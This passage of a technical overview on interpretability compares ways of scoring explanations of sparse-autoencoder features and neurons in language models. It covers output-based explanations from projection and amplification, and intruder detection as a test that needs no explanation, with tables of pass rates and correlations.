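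The two scores also tested different explanations. The explainer wrote one from activating text and the other from the tokens that the intervention made more likely. The negative relation therefore suggests that some features with low fuzzing scores have a simple description that fuzzing doesn't test. It doesn't mean that accurate explanations of a feature's inputs make wrong predictions about its effects.

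### Explanations based on output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) presents two ways of writing explanations from a feature's effects. Projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final state into a score for each possible next token. Amplification fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and finds which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens into an explanation.

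One example is a feature that fires on text about bidding and business competition, and whose output tokens are forms of the word "war". An explanation based on only the inputs or only the outputs would be incomplete. Together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war".

They used two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continues prompts such as "I think that" with the feature amplified, and then with each of two random features amplified. A judge model picks the set of texts that fits the explanation, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. The percentages that passed were:

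| Source of the explanation | Gemma 2 SAE features: input | Gemma 2 SAE features: output | Llama 3.1 neurons: input | Llama 3.1 neurons: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Activating text, best by simulation score | not run | not run | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

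The second row is the most relevant to prediction scores because its explanations, which come from Transluce, were selected for their high simulation scores. They did better than ordinary explanations on the input test, but only about six points better than guessing on the output test.

Output-based explanations do not always describe a feature's effects better than explanations from activating text. For SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, explanations from activating text passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for amplification and 64.2% for projection. Combining the sources worked best on both tests for the Gemma features in the table.

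The output-based methods also work for features that never fire in the available corpus, so a prediction test has no positive cases for them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the explanations and token lists to build new prompts for a sample of these features in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from one type of SAE and 9% from another.

### Judging a feature without an explanation

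Another way to separate the feature from its explanation is to test the feature without an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with a task called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five texts of 32 tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it about equally strongly and have the active tokens marked. The intruder activates other features and has random tokens marked. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

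The researchers did the task themselves for 56 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features, and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can replace people fairly well on this task.

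They also tried a version that takes less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether activating texts resemble each other more than they resemble other texts. The correlations with explanation-based scores were:

| Test without an explanation | Fuzzing (F1) | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Intruder detection by people | 0.69 | 0.50 |
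| Embedding comparison | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Intruder detection agrees more closely with fuzzing than with detection, perhaps because intruder detection and fuzzing both mark tokens. The difference is uncertain, because with 56 features the rough 95% intervals for the language model's correlations overlap, running from 0.59 to 0.84 for fuzzing and from 0.39 to 0.74 for detection. The marks may also let a solver pick out the intruder because its marks look scattered, without working out what the other four texts have in common.

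If solvers easily find the intruder but the explanation gets a low score, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the problem is probably the explanation or the scorer. If both scores are low, the feature may have no clear pattern in its inputs, though it could still have a simple effect on the output. Two high scores don't show that the model learned the feature, because a feature tied to one word in a random model would probably score well on both tests.
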